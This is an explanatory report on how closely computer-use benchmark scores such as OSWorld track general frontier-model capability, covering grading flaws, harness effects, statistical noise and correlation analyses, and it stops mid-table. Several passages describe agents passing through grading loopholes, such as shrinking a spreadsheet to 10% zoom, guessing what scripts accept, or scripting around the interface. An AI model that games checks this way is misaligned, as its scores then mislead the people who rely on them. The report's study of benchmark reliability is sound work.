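# How Closely Computer-Use Agent Scores Track General Frontier Model Capability

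## What computer-use benchmarks and general capability measures record

A computer-use agent is an AI model, together with any software around it, that carries out tasks on a computer by looking at the screen and sending mouse, keyboard or code actions. It might correct a spreadsheet or fill in an online form, using the same windows and menus as a person would. Researchers measure these agents with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for judging whether each one was completed. The best known is OSWorld, where the top score rose from about 12% in 2024 to about 85% in 2026. AI models also became much better at coding, mathematics and most other measured work in that period. Computer-use scores may not simply follow this general improvement, because developers also train models specifically to operate interfaces, and that training could move the scores by itself.

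### A single OSWorld task

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) assembled the 369 Ubuntu Linux tasks in *OSWorld* from forums, tutorials and their own experience. The tasks use ordinary programs such as Chrome, LibreOffice and the image editor GIMP, sometimes several at once. In one task, the agent must delete Amazon's cookies from Chrome.

Before the agent sees anything, the benchmark's software reads a configuration file and starts a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside a real one, from a saved snapshot. Every agent therefore starts from the same state, and a wrong click does no lasting damage. Setup commands then open programs, load files or resize windows, because the designers wanted many tasks to start in the middle of somebody's work. For example, when a task asks the agent to copy an image to the cursor's position, the setup opens a document and presses the down key eight times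 to move the cursor to the ninth line.

Next the agent receives the instruction in plain English and a screenshot of the desktop. Some test runs add the accessibility tree, a text listing of the buttons, menus and fields on the screen. The agent answers with a line of Python code that represents a physical action, such as click(300, 540), which clicks the mouse 300 pixels across the screen and 540 down. The virtual machine carries out the action and sends back a new screenshot, and the cycle repeats. In the cookie task, the agent would probably go through Chrome's menu to its privacy settings, then to a list of sites, then to a delete button, but the benchmark doesn't require a particular route. The loop ends when the agent declares the task done, declares it impossible, or reaches the step limit, which Xie and colleagues set at 15.

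After the agent finishes, a script written for this task fetches Chrome's cookie data from the virtual machine and checks whether Amazon's cookies are gone. If they are, the agent scores 1. Some tasks give a fraction for partial success, and a few are deliberately impossible, so the agent scores by recognising that they can't be done. The benchmark has 134 different evaluation functions.

The score records the state in which the agent left the machine, which depends on several abilities. The agent has to understand the request, know where Chrome keeps the setting, notice when a click has missed its target, and turn an intention such as "press Save" into the right position on the screen, which researchers call grounding. Failure at any of these can produce the same score of zero. Understanding a request looks like general capability, while grounding looks more like a trained skill, so a single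 percentage alone cannot show where an improvement came from.

The original study's results now matter only as the starting point of the trend. People completed 72.36% of the tasks, while the best model completed 12.24% and the worst 0.99%. No model completed more than 6.57% of the workflows that ran across several applications. Xie and colleagues attributed the failures mainly to poor grounding and a lack of knowledge about how particular programs work.

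### The 2025 revision and two other benchmarks

In July 2025 XLANG Lab, which maintains OSWorld, released a revised version called OSWorld-Verified. The lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes how a team of roughly ten spent about two months making repairs in response to more than 300 reported problems. Websites had changed their pages or begun to block automated visitors. Some instructions were ambiguous, such as one that didn't specify the shade of a purple background, and some scripts rejected correct work, such as a spreadsheet formula that differed from the expected one but gave the same result. Other groups had meanwhile patched their own copies, in some cases changing tasks to get higher scores, so their results were no longer comparable.

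XLANG Lab mostly repaired the scoring scripts and left the tasks alone, to keep some continuity with older scores. It also began running other groups' agents on its own cloud machines under the same conditions. But it asks developers to compare new results only with other results on the revised version, so a trend line from 2024 to 2026 would mix scores from two versions of the benchmark. The number of tasks also varies slightly, because XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* website lets testers leave out eight that depend on Google Drive. Many published scores are therefore based on 361 tasks.

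Two other benchmarks recur in the evidence. WebArena is older and covers only work on websites. Its 812 tasks come from 241 templates, so many are variants of one another. OSWorld 2.0, which XLANG Lab released in June 2026, is a separate and much harder set of 108 long workflows. The median workflow takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Scripts check an average of about 27 weighted points per task, producing two scores that differ greatly. The partial score is the average share of checkpoints passed, and the strict score is the share of tasks finished without missing any.

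### The top scores in late 2026

The leading models have passed the human score of 72% on OSWorld-Verified. In June, R&D World (2026) compiled these scores from the makers' own documents: 85.4% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, 85.0% for Claude Fable 5, 83.4% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 78.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The first two differ by one or two tasks out of 361. The comparison with people is inexact because the human score comes from the 2024 version of the tasks, before they were repaired.

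Developers have since turned to the harder benchmark. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for its September 2026 model, reports a score on OSWorld 2.0 but none on OSWorld-Verified. The table below gives the highest partial score for each of the five leading makers, as listed in late November by Steel.dev, a website that collects published agent results.

| System | Maker | Partial score | Strict score | Conditions |
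|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 77.9% | 41.7% | Anthropic modified tasks and grading |
| Sai | Simular | 73.0% | 28.25% | Simular helped to write the benchmark |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 72.6% | not listed | Offline tasks only |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 69.2% | not listed | Offline tasks only; best of three runs |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 66.9% | 32.0% | Meta's own harness |

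A harness is the software around a model that supplies its prompt, tools, screenshots and step limit. The makers reported all five results themselves, and almost no two rows share the same conditions, so the ranking is only rough. Claude Fable 5.1 ranks first on changed tasks, and its lead might shrink or grow under the official settings. The strict column is a better measure of how much work the agents finish. Even the agent with the highest strict score left more than half of the workflows incomplete.

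The tracker had no entry for the two strongest general models, both from November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announces improvements in coding, reasoning and vision, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises better computer use. The general and computer-use rankings therefore currently cover different releases at the very top.

### Three kinds of general measure

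Testing whether computer-use scores track general capability requires a measure of general capability, and researchers use three kinds. The broadest is a composite index, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI statistically infers each benchmark's difficulty from the results of the models tested on it, so success on a hard benchmark counts for more. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch set the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model needs at least four benchmark results to receive a value. Epoch also fits a curve for each benchmark that gives the expected score at any ECI level, so readers can see whether a model does better or worse on that benchmark than its ECI predicts.

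Epoch acknowledges two weaknesses of the ECI that are directly relevant to computer use. A highly specialised model may have a low ECI even if it is very capable in its own field, and developers can tune models for popular benchmarks, which inflates the scores of the models tuned most.

Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, publishes a second composite, the Intelligence Index. Its article *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) places Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon at 60 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 59. Scores on this index are hard to compare across months. OpenAI's September page gave GPT-6 Astra 61.2, while the November article puts it level with a model at 57, presumably because Artificial Analysis had revised the index in between.

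Coding benchmarks are narrower, but almost every developer reports them. Each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified gives the model the code of a real software project and a description of a fault, and the model has to write a change that makes the project's tests pass. According to gentic.news' *GPT-5.5*, most frontier models in 2026 solve more than 80% of the tasks, and the best, Claude Fable 5, solves 95%. Scores this close to the maximum distinguish poorly between strong models, and OSWorld-Verified is starting to have the same problem.

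The third kind of measure covers what goes into a model, namely its size and training compute. Size is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, and training compute is the total amount of calculation used to train the model. No one can tune either to a benchmark, but the leading companies seldom publish them, so this evidence comes mostly from families of openly released models in several sizes.

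### Three meanings of "track"

Computer-use scores can track a general capability index in three senses. The first is that both rise over time, as they would if both doubled in two years. That is a weak finding, since almost any two measures of AI rose over the same years. The second sense is more demanding and requires that models available at one date rank in the same order on both measures. The third is causal and requires that both scores respond to the same inputs, so that a larger model or a longer general training run improves computer use as much as other capabilities. The scores would not track each other in this sense if interface training improved computer use alone.

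The usual statistic for the second sense is Spearman's rank correlation coefficient. Researchers rank the models on each benchmark, take the difference d between each model's two ranks, and compute 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and no two are tied. The coefficient is 1 when the two orders are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. A value near 0 means that a model's rank on one benchmark is little help in predicting its rank on the other.

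An invented example shows how the first sense can hold while the second fails.

| Model | Year | General index | Computer-use score | General rank in its year | Computer-use rank in its year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2024 | 40 | 22 | 4 | 3 |
| B | 2024 | 42 | 28 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 2024 | 44 | 20 | 2 | 4 |
| D | 2024 | 46 | 26 | 1 | 2 |
| E | 2026 | 60 | 66 | 4 | 2 |
| F | 2026 | 62 | 60 | 3 | 4 |
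| G | 2026 | 64 | 68 | 2 | 1 |
| H | 2026 | 66 | 62 | 1 | 3 |

Between 2024 and 2026, the average general index rises from 43 to 63 and the average computer-use score from 24 to 64. Within each year, the rank correlation between the two measures is 0. Pooling all eight models raises it to 0.76, but only because every 2026 model outscores every 2024 model on both measures. Any study that pools models from several years risks mistaking improvement over time for a strong relationship between the measures.

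Computer-use and general capability rankings can differ at a single date. On the offline part of OSWorld 2.0, OpenAI lists GPT-6 Astra at 72.6%, Claude Opus 5 at 70.2% and the older GPT-5.6 Sol at 65.7%. On the Intelligence Index, as reported on the same page, Opus 5 leads with 63.1, followed by Astra with 61.2 and Sol with 60.9. Astra and Opus 5 swap places, but the margins between them are narrow on both measures, and three models are far too few to support a general claim.

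The choice of general measure can matter just as much. The risk assessment for Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the model as "not more capable overall" than Claude Fable 5. Yet Opus 5 scores higher on OSWorld 2.0, 70.6% to 66.1% in the figures that Steel.dev collected. By Anthropic's assessment, Opus 5 is therefore unusually good at computer use for its general level, but its score is about what one would expect from the Intelligence Index, where OpenAI's table has it one point above Fable 5.

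Even perfect agreement between computer-use and general capability rankings would not show that general capability causes higher computer-use scores. A company with a large budget can afford both a better general model and more interface training, and its models would then lead both rankings without one lead causing the other. To separate the effects of general capability and interface training, researchers have to change one input and hold the others fixed, for example by comparing sizes within one model family or by giving the same model extra interface training.

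### What depends on the answer

If computer-use scores track general capability, each better model will also be better at using software, and a forecaster can estimate that progress from a general index. If they do not, a high coding score would be a poor reason to trust a model with a booking system, and developers would have to pay separately for recordings of people using software and for practice environments with reliable grading. The repairs to OSWorld suggest that the environments alone are expensive.

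When XLANG Lab re-ran the leading agents in 2025, it found signs that both specialised training and general improvement raise scores. It distinguishes general models, for which computer use is one ability among many, from specialised models, which developers train mainly to operate interfaces. XLANG Lab writes that the success of the leading models "primarily stems from extensive human trajectory data", meaning step-by-step records of people doing such tasks, but it also credits general improvement. OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which XLANG Lab treats as having no specific computer-use training, reached 23.0% at its best, against about 5% for the earlier GPT-4o. Claude 4 Sonnet, a general model, scored 43.9%, compared with 40.0% for the specialised UI-TARS.

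The o3 result is more informative than the Claude result, although o3's score fell to 9.1% under a different step limit. Better reasoning seems to have produced a real gain but still left o3 far behind a specialised model. The Claude result is harder to interpret because a general model may also have had a lot of interface training.

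## How much of an OSWorld score comes from coding, clicking and noise

Claude 4 Sonnet's 3.9-point lead over UI-TARS is doubtful evidence of better interface skill. An agent can complete many OSWorld tasks by writing code, and a gap of a few points is within the margin of error for 361 tasks. Changing the software around a model can also shift its score by more than that.

### The task audit

Epoch AI reviewed OSWorld when the best scores were close to 70%. One author inspected all 361 tasks and recorded whether an agent could finish each one in a terminal (a window for typed commands), whether scripts could replace much of the intended clicking, and whether the task had a serious error. The other author gave a second opinion on a random sample. Most of the published percentages reflect how often the two agreed, so they are informed estimates.

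| Kind of task | Share of tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Needs only a terminal | About 15% | Force a frozen copy of LibreOffice Writer to quit from the command line |
| Scripts can replace much of the clicking | About 30% | Fill every blank cell in part of a spreadsheet with the value above it |
| Has a serious error | About 10% | Calculate a price from a table, where the stored answer is 24.93 but a recalculation gives 25.27 |
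| Relies on live web data | About 10% | Find the cheapest New York hotel for two adults next weekend |
| Has ambiguous instructions | Many, with no firm figure | Align "the first textbox" on three slides to the right, centre and left |

The terminal and script groups do not overlap, so together they make up about 45% of the benchmark, or roughly 160 tasks. A task in either group may also be faulty, ambiguous or dependent on a website.

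The spreadsheet task shows how a script can replace clicking. The file is already open when the agent starts, so the agent has to look at the screen to see which file the instruction means. After that, a few lines of Python can fill the cells. A person would probably select cells and use menus, but the evaluation script checks only the finished file, so either method can earn full marks. Epoch AI found that agents used scripts even when their harness had no tool for running code. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4 installed two Python packages for handling tables before extracting contact details from some documents. Epoch AI did not count how often this happens.

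The errors can lower or raise a score. One task asks for rental cars in Boston from the 10th to the 11th of next month. The script rejects any search not set to noon on both days, although the instruction mentions no time. In another task, the user complains that a spreadsheet's cells are too big. The script checks only that the zoom level is below 260%, so an agent that shrinks the sheet to an unreadable 10% passes.

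Live websites make a score depend partly on the date of the test. The script for the hotel task looks for elements at exact positions in the code of TripAdvisor's page, so a redesign would make the task impossible to pass.

Ambiguity is harder to measure. In the slides task, "align" could refer to the text or to the box around it. On two slides, several boxes form a group, so "the first textbox" could mean the whole group or only the top box. One author thought the task fatally ambiguous, while the other guessed the intended reading. Epoch AI suggests that ambiguity affects at most 28% of tasks, because people completed 72% of the original set. The share could be higher, since a person who guesses correctly still passes. The leading models now score about 85%, so they must either guess well or have learned from similar tasks what the scripts accept.

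### What the mix of tasks does to the comparison

If an agent improves by 20 percentage points on the 45% of tasks that it can do largely with code, and not at all on the rest, its OSWorld score rises by 0.45 × 20 = 9 points. If an agent improves by 20 points on only the other 55%, its score rises by 11. The two gains look almost the same in a table of results, although the first agent is no better at using an interface.

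Some of the agreement between OSWorld and coding benchmarks therefore probably arises because both partly measure coding. A model that is good at coding will tend to do well on both, so a high correlation would be weak evidence that general capability carries over to clicking. But 45% is an upper limit on the share of tasks that depend on code, because an agent can also do most of the scriptable tasks through the interface.

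Ambiguous tasks probably raise the correlation too. Researchers at Epoch AI found fewer instructions hopelessly unclear the better they knew the conventions for slides, images or code. Broad knowledge of how people work should help a model in the same way, and a general index would also reflect that knowledge.

OSWorld gives little weight to long planning because most of its tasks are short. According to an analysis by Abhyankar and colleagues that Epoch AI cites, the median task takes six actions, enough to fill the background layer of an image with green, and only about 12% of tasks need more than 20. A model that improved mainly at long projects might therefore gain little on OSWorld.

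This leaves about 200 tasks that an agent must do mostly through the interface. About 180 of them are sound if the errors are spread evenly. The usual single percentage combines these tasks with the rest. A score on them alone would be a better measure of interface skill, though an agent would still have to understand the request and know the program.

Results for the same model with and without coding actions give a rough idea of how much code helps. In a coding action, the agent runs a script or terminal command instead of using the graphical interface. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, an August 2026 copy of the official results, marks which systems had coding actions, and six of the ten highest-scoring did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.1% by itself and 81.5% inside Pointer Agent, a framework that allows coding actions.

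The 9.4-point gain can't all be credited to code, because a framework also changes the prompts and how the agent plans and checks its work. Of four frameworks built around Claude Opus 4.5, the one without coding actions scored 67.1% at 100 steps, while the three with them scored 66.0%, 74.5% and 76.3% on a single attempt per task. Code probably helps, but the choice of framework seems to matter about as much. Agents officially listed as having no coding actions may also still use scripts, as the Claude Sonnet 4 run shows.

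### How large a gap has to be

The 361 tasks are a small sample of the things people do on computers, and a different sample would have given a somewhat different score. The standard error measures how much a score typically varies from sample to sample. For a single run, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of tasks completed and n is the number of tasks. At 80% on 361 tasks, this is √(0.8 × 0.2/361) = 0.021, or 2.1 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends about twice that in each direction, so a score of 80% is compatible with a true success rate from 76% to 84%.

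The error is larger when comparing two models, because both scores are uncertain. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference between two models near 80% is √2 × 2.1, or 3.0 points. A lead of two or three points is then within one standard error, and a gap must be nearly six points to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The gap between Claude 4 Sonnet and UI-TARS is not significant, because the standard error of the difference is about 3.7 points at their lower scores.

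The same is true at the top of the official board. In Yutori's copy, Claude Fable 5 scores 86.0% and Claude Opus 5 scores 83.4%, from one run each. The 2.6-point gap is about nine tasks, and its standard error is 2.7 points. Two equally good models would differ by at least this much about a third of the time.

This calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because it ignores the fact that both models faced the same tasks. A task that both complete or both fail contributes nothing to the gap, so researchers can use a paired test, which uses only the tasks where the results differ. If the models are equally good, each should complete about half of these.

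Whether the nine-task gap between Fable 5 and Opus 5 passes the paired test depends on how often the models disagree. If their results were independent, they would disagree on about 94 tasks, and a nine-task lead could easily be luck. If they disagreed on only 17, with Fable 5 winning 13 and Opus 5 winning four, the lead would just pass the 5% test. Models from one company may well fail on many of the same tasks, so small gaps can be real. But a reader cannot run the test from the two percentages alone, because they do not show how many tasks the models disagreed on.

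The same model may complete a task in one run and fail it in the next because its outputs are partly random. Averaging several runs removes much of this variation, but it doesn't reduce the error that comes from the choice of tasks.

Suppose a model always completes 70% of the tasks, never completes 10%, and completes the other 20% half of the time. Its average score is 80%, and one run has the standard error of 2.1 points calculated above. Averaging five runs cuts the part due to randomness between runs from 1.2 points to 0.5, but the total standard error only falls to 1.8, and even unlimited runs would leave it at about 1.7. More runs are most useful in a paired comparison, because using the same tasks already removes much of the other error.

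Most systems on the official board were run only once, which is why their scores are listed with a standard deviation of 0.0. The best-tested entry is Agent S3, a framework from Simular that uses GPT-5. Over ten runs it averaged 62.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. An agent's score can therefore differ by one or two points between runs even when nothing about the agent has changed.

Averaging ten runs gives a more precise score for the same agent, whereas letting an agent make ten attempts and submit the best makes it a stronger agent that costs more to run. The board has a version of Agent S3 that submits the best of ten attempts, and it scores 69.9%.

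### The ceiling near 90%

If about 10% of the tasks are invalid, a perfect agent might score only about 90%. This limit is not exact, because some faulty scripts mark incorrect work as correct and XLANG Lab keeps repairing tasks. Still, the highest official score in August was close to it, at 90.2%, from an Intelligence Indeed framework that uses coding actions.

Scores bunch together near this limit. The table shows this for five models that Anthropic tested on the same computer-use harness, comparing their OSWorld-Verified scores with their scores on SWE-bench Pro, a harder version of the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, and the two Sonnet models belong to a cheaper line.

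| Model | SWE-bench Pro | OSWorld-Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 80.3% | 85.0% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 77.8% | 85.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.2% | 83.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.2% | 81.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.1% | 78.5% |

The coding scores span 22 points and the computer-use scores span seven, or about 25 tasks. Mythos 5 leads Opus 4.8 by 11 points in coding but by less than two on OSWorld-Verified. The ceiling may explain this, or the models may actually differ less at short computer tasks than at difficult programming. The models rank in almost the same order on both measures, so the scores still appear related across the whole group, but among the top three that relationship depends on differences of a few tasks.

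Correlations weaken when models' scores are close together, because the real differences shrink while the measurement error stays roughly the same. Suppose OSWorld scores were perfectly related to a general index except for a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. In a mixed group of models whose true scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the expected correlation would be √(15²/(15² + 2²)), or 0.99. In a group of leading models with a standard deviation of only 2 points, it would be 0.71. Cutting the error to 1 point, perhaps by averaging runs, would raise it to 0.89. A weak correlation among leading models is therefore poor evidence that computer-use ability no longer tracks general capability, unless the researchers have allowed for this error.

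### One model, several scores

In May 2026 Anthropic changed how it runs OSWorld-Verified and re-tested its earlier models. It fixed a bug in the tool that lets a model zoom in on part of the screen, which had affected cases where the model sent several actions together. It also raised the limit on a model's output per turn, including its reasoning, from 16,000 to 128,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Anthropic concluded that it had been underreporting scores across its model families.

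| Model | Earlier score | Revised score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | About 72.5% | 78.5% | About +6.0 points |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 79.6% | 85.4% | +5.8 points |

The earlier Mythos Preview score comes from Anthropic's April system card and was already an average of five runs. The revised Sonnet figure appears in Anthropic's June system card for Claude Sonnet 5. Each model gained the equivalent of more than 20 tasks without further training. Anthropic gives only the combined effect of the two changes, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the bug fix and how much from the extra room to reason.

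The revision hardly changed Mythos Preview's lead over Sonnet 4.6, which was about 7.1 points before and 6.9 points after. But a reader who compared the old Mythos Preview score with the new Sonnet 4.6 score would see a gap of only 1.1 points and might conclude that the cheaper model had nearly caught up.

Some public rankings mix scores from before and after the revision. Steel.dev's October list shows Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its revised score of 78.5% and the larger Claude Opus 4.6 with its pre-revision score of 72.7%. Sonnet appears almost six points better, but the two models' pre-revision scores were practically equal. In a study using such a list, the effect of the revision would look like a difference in computer-use skill.

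The step limit can matter even more. On the official board, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9% with 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100. The specialised model OpenCUA-72B gained much less, rising from 39.0% to 45.0% over the same range. Sonnet's lead therefore grew from about four points to 18, so a comparison between general and specialised models can depend heavily on the step limit.

Developers also make smaller adjustments. OpenAI's *CUA eval extra information* (2025) describes how the company tested its first computer-use agent in January 2025. OpenAI moved the dock, the bar of program icons, from the left of the screen to the right because this slightly improved performance. It allowed up to 200 steps by default and added tips to the prompt, such as copying and pasting text when a typing mistake seemed likely. These adjustments aren't improper, but they make the result hard to compare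 with one from the standard setup. Larger changes, such as adding a second model to do the clicking, can alter a score much more, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 has two published scores that are far apart.

The same model and harness may score differently on a later test because the benchmark has changed. Epoch AI found that the July 2025 revision had updated most of the task instructions as well as the scoring scripts, and that about 10% of the instructions, or 36 tasks, had changed again since then. If repairs turned a third of those tasks from failures into passes, the score would rise by more than three points, which is about the gap between many neighbouring models in the rankings.

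## Correlations across many models and benchmarks

Task repairs, a different harness or luck can move a model's OSWorld score by several points, so comparing two models gives weak evidence. Larger collections of scores average out much of this noise. With dozens of models and benchmarks, researchers can calculate how well general capability predicts each score and check whether the errors follow a pattern. If interface training raises computer-use scores separately from general capability, the models with the most interface training should score higher than their general capability predicts.

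### Predicting a score from general capability

The ECI comes from a single equation, which Epoch AI fits to all the scores in its database at once:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

Here m is a model and b is a benchmark. C_m is the model's capability, which Epoch AI publishes as the model's ECI. D_b is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and α_b is its slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as capability increases. σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. When a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the expected score is 50%.

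For example, a curve with D = 137.5 and α = 0.27 roughly fits the scores that Epoch AI lists for OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems. Claude Opus 4.1, run without extended thinking, has an ECI of 138.59, so its predicted score is σ(0.27 × 1.09) = σ(0.294), or 57%. It scored 40%, so its residual, the actual score minus the predicted one, is −17 points. OpenAI's o3-mini at its medium setting has practically the same general capability, with an ECI of 138.58, and therefore the same predicted score, but it scored 64%, which is a residual of +7 and 24 points higher than Claude Opus 4.1.

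The Claude residual almost disappears when Opus 4.1 has a thinking budget of about 27,000 tokens. At that setting, its ECI is 140.63, its predicted score is 70% and its actual score is 69%. A residual can therefore reflect how the testers ran a model as well as what its developer trained it to do.

A model with unusually heavy interface training should have a positive residual on OSWorld. But the index used to predict a model's OSWorld score is partly based on that score. Epoch AI's current fit covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks, including OSWorld and OSWorld 2.0. A high OSWorld score therefore raises the model's ECI, which raises its predicted OSWorld score and shrinks the residual. The effect is small for a model with 30 results, but OSWorld could supply a quarter of the data for a model with the minimum of four. Refitting the index without any computer-use benchmarks would fix this. Epoch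 AI's separate indices for mathematics and software engineering do not solve the equivalent problem in those fields, because they use benchmarks that are also in the general index.

### How well one number fits

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the equation and fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. R², the share of the variation in scores that the predictions account for, averaged 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40. An equation with one number per model evidently accounts for most of the variation on these benchmarks, but the same scores had helped to set its parameters, and fitting known scores is easier than predicting new ones.

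The exceptions point to differences between companies. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which asks where a photograph was taken, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates on code and Google DeepMind on images and other media. The implications for computer use are unclear, since an agent needs vision to find a button and can use code for up to 45% of OSWorld. OSWorld was one of the 38 benchmarks, but the paper discusses residuals only for SWE-bench Verified and GeoBench.

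Ho and colleagues also tested whether developers tune models for particular benchmarks. They counted a benchmark as "optimized-for" if a leading company had ever reported a score on it, and compared nine such benchmarks, including OSWorld, with ten others. All 19 dated from 2024 or later. Models' estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the optimized-for benchmarks. The frontier advances about 0.55 units a year on the paper's original scale, so the difference amounts to less than three months of progress. It was not statistically significant.

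That result is reassuring about tuning in general but is much weaker evidence about computer use, because OSWorld was only one of the nine benchmarks. If interface training had raised OSWorld results by a full unit, equal to nearly two years of progress, and left the other eight unchanged, the group's average would have risen by only about 0.11 units.

### The correlation matrix

Epoch AI also calculated the rank correlation between every pair of 15 benchmarks, chosen so that each pair shared at least five tested models. The median correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category (mathematics, coding, reasoning or "other") and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A model's rank on one benchmark is therefore typically almost as good a guide to its rank on a benchmark in another category as to its rank on a second benchmark in the same category.

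Single benchmarks correlate even more strongly with the ECI itself, at a median of 0.90. Some of this correlation is automatic, because each benchmark is an input to the ECI. The correlations range from 0.46 to 0.96, so at least one benchmark ranks models considerably differently from the ECI.

Epoch AI's written analysis does not mention OSWorld, and none of the four categories is for computer use, so the 0.90 should not be quoted as the correlation between general capability and computer-use scores. The matrix supports a looser argument by analogy. Models rank similarly on mathematics and coding, even though these look like quite different skills, so they may well rank similarly on computer use too.

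Individual entries in the matrix can be very imprecise. Five models can be ranked in 120 orders, and five of those have a rank correlation of 0.9 or more with any fixed ranking. Two unrelated benchmarks that shared only five models would therefore reach 0.9 about 4% of the time. Fifteen benchmarks make 105 pairs, so a few high values could be due to chance if many pairs shared only five models. The medians are steadier because they summarise all the pairs.

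### Models released years apart

A more serious problem is that pooling models from different years inflates correlations, as the invented example of eight models showed. Epoch AI cites METR Time Horizons, which measures how long a task models can complete, as the extreme case. It covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, which leaves more room for its results to differ from those of other benchmarks.

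Release date is therefore a confounder, a third factor that moves with both scores, and its effect is large because progress is fast. Epoch AI estimates that the highest ECI has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, two leading models released 18 months apart would differ by about 21 points. On the OTIS curve above, a gap that size can raise a score from 6% to 94%. Interface training would have to be extremely effective for the older model to score higher on OSWorld.

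Statisticians can remove the date trend with a partial correlation. If x and y are two benchmarks and d is release date, the correlation left after the adjustment is

(r_xy − r_xd·r_yd) / √((1 − r_xd²)(1 − r_yd²))

where each r is the ordinary correlation between the two things in its subscript. Suppose two benchmarks correlate at 0.73, and each correlates at 0.71 with release date. The adjusted value is (0.73 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or about 0.46. The relationship survives, but it is much weaker than the raw figure suggests.

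The 0.71 is realistic, since Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found that release date accounted for about half the variation in a general capability factor (R² = 0.505, or a correlation of 0.71). Zhu used a July 2026 snapshot of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, where one firm tests every model the same way, so differences between harnesses should matter less than in Epoch AI's data. The main analysis covered 96 model configurations with scores on all 12 benchmarks. A configuration is one model at one reasoning setting, so some of the 96 were the same model at different settings.

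The general factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks shared before Zhu removed the date trend from each benchmark, and 59.6% afterward. The 95% interval for this fall of 14.9 points runs from −5.3 to 32.7, so it is still largely unclear how much of the factor is due to dates. Ryan Kearns's earlier adjustment for model size, which Zhu took as a template, lowered the mean correlation between benchmarks from 0.64 to 0.48. Both results suggest that something general remains after the obvious trend is removed.

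Newer models are more capable, so removing the date trend removes real progress as well as any coincidence of timing. The adjusted correlation shows only whether models from about the same date rank similarly on the benchmarks being compared.

None of Zhu's 12 benchmarks requires a model to operate a screen. The closest are Terminal-Bench, which uses the command line, two tests of tool use in conversation, and GDPval, a set of professional tasks. Zhu predicted each of these four from the other 11 benchmarks. A simple average of the other scores accounted for 77% of the variation. Using three separate factors raised this to 81%, but they did worse than the average under a different family of prediction methods. General capability therefore predicts text-based agent work fairly well. The test was somewhat easy, because the predictors still included the other three agent and professional benchmarks.

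Comparing only recent models avoids the date problem, but their OSWorld scores can be too close to the maximum to show differences in capability. In *CUA-Speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on a representative set of 50 OSWorld tasks, and it scored 91.6% at both low and medium reasoning effort. On the harder OSWorld 2.0, it scored 35.3% at low effort and 59.9% at medium, a difference of 24.6 points.

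### The second component

Principal component analysis can show whether computer-use benchmarks share something that other benchmarks lack, which pairwise correlations cannot. The analyst first puts all benchmarks on a common scale, then finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most across models, called the first principal component. Each later component is the weighted sum that varies most while being uncorrelated with all earlier ones. The analyst adds components until they account for all the variation.

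If two benchmarks correlate at r, the first component is their sum and accounts for (1 + r)/2 of the variance, while the second is their difference and accounts for (1 − r)/2. At r = 0.7, the shares are 85% and 15%. A model with a high value on the second component is better at one benchmark than its overall level suggests, so specialisation should appear in the second component, much as it does in the residuals of the ECI.

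Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies this method to benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component held about half of the variance. All of its weights were positive, so a model that rates highly on it tends to do well on everything. The second component was a contrast between two groups of benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight on second component |
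|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work in a simulated company | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Desktop tasks through a graphical interface | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Desktop tasks | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Predicting where a falling ball will land | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Questions about videos | −0.35 |

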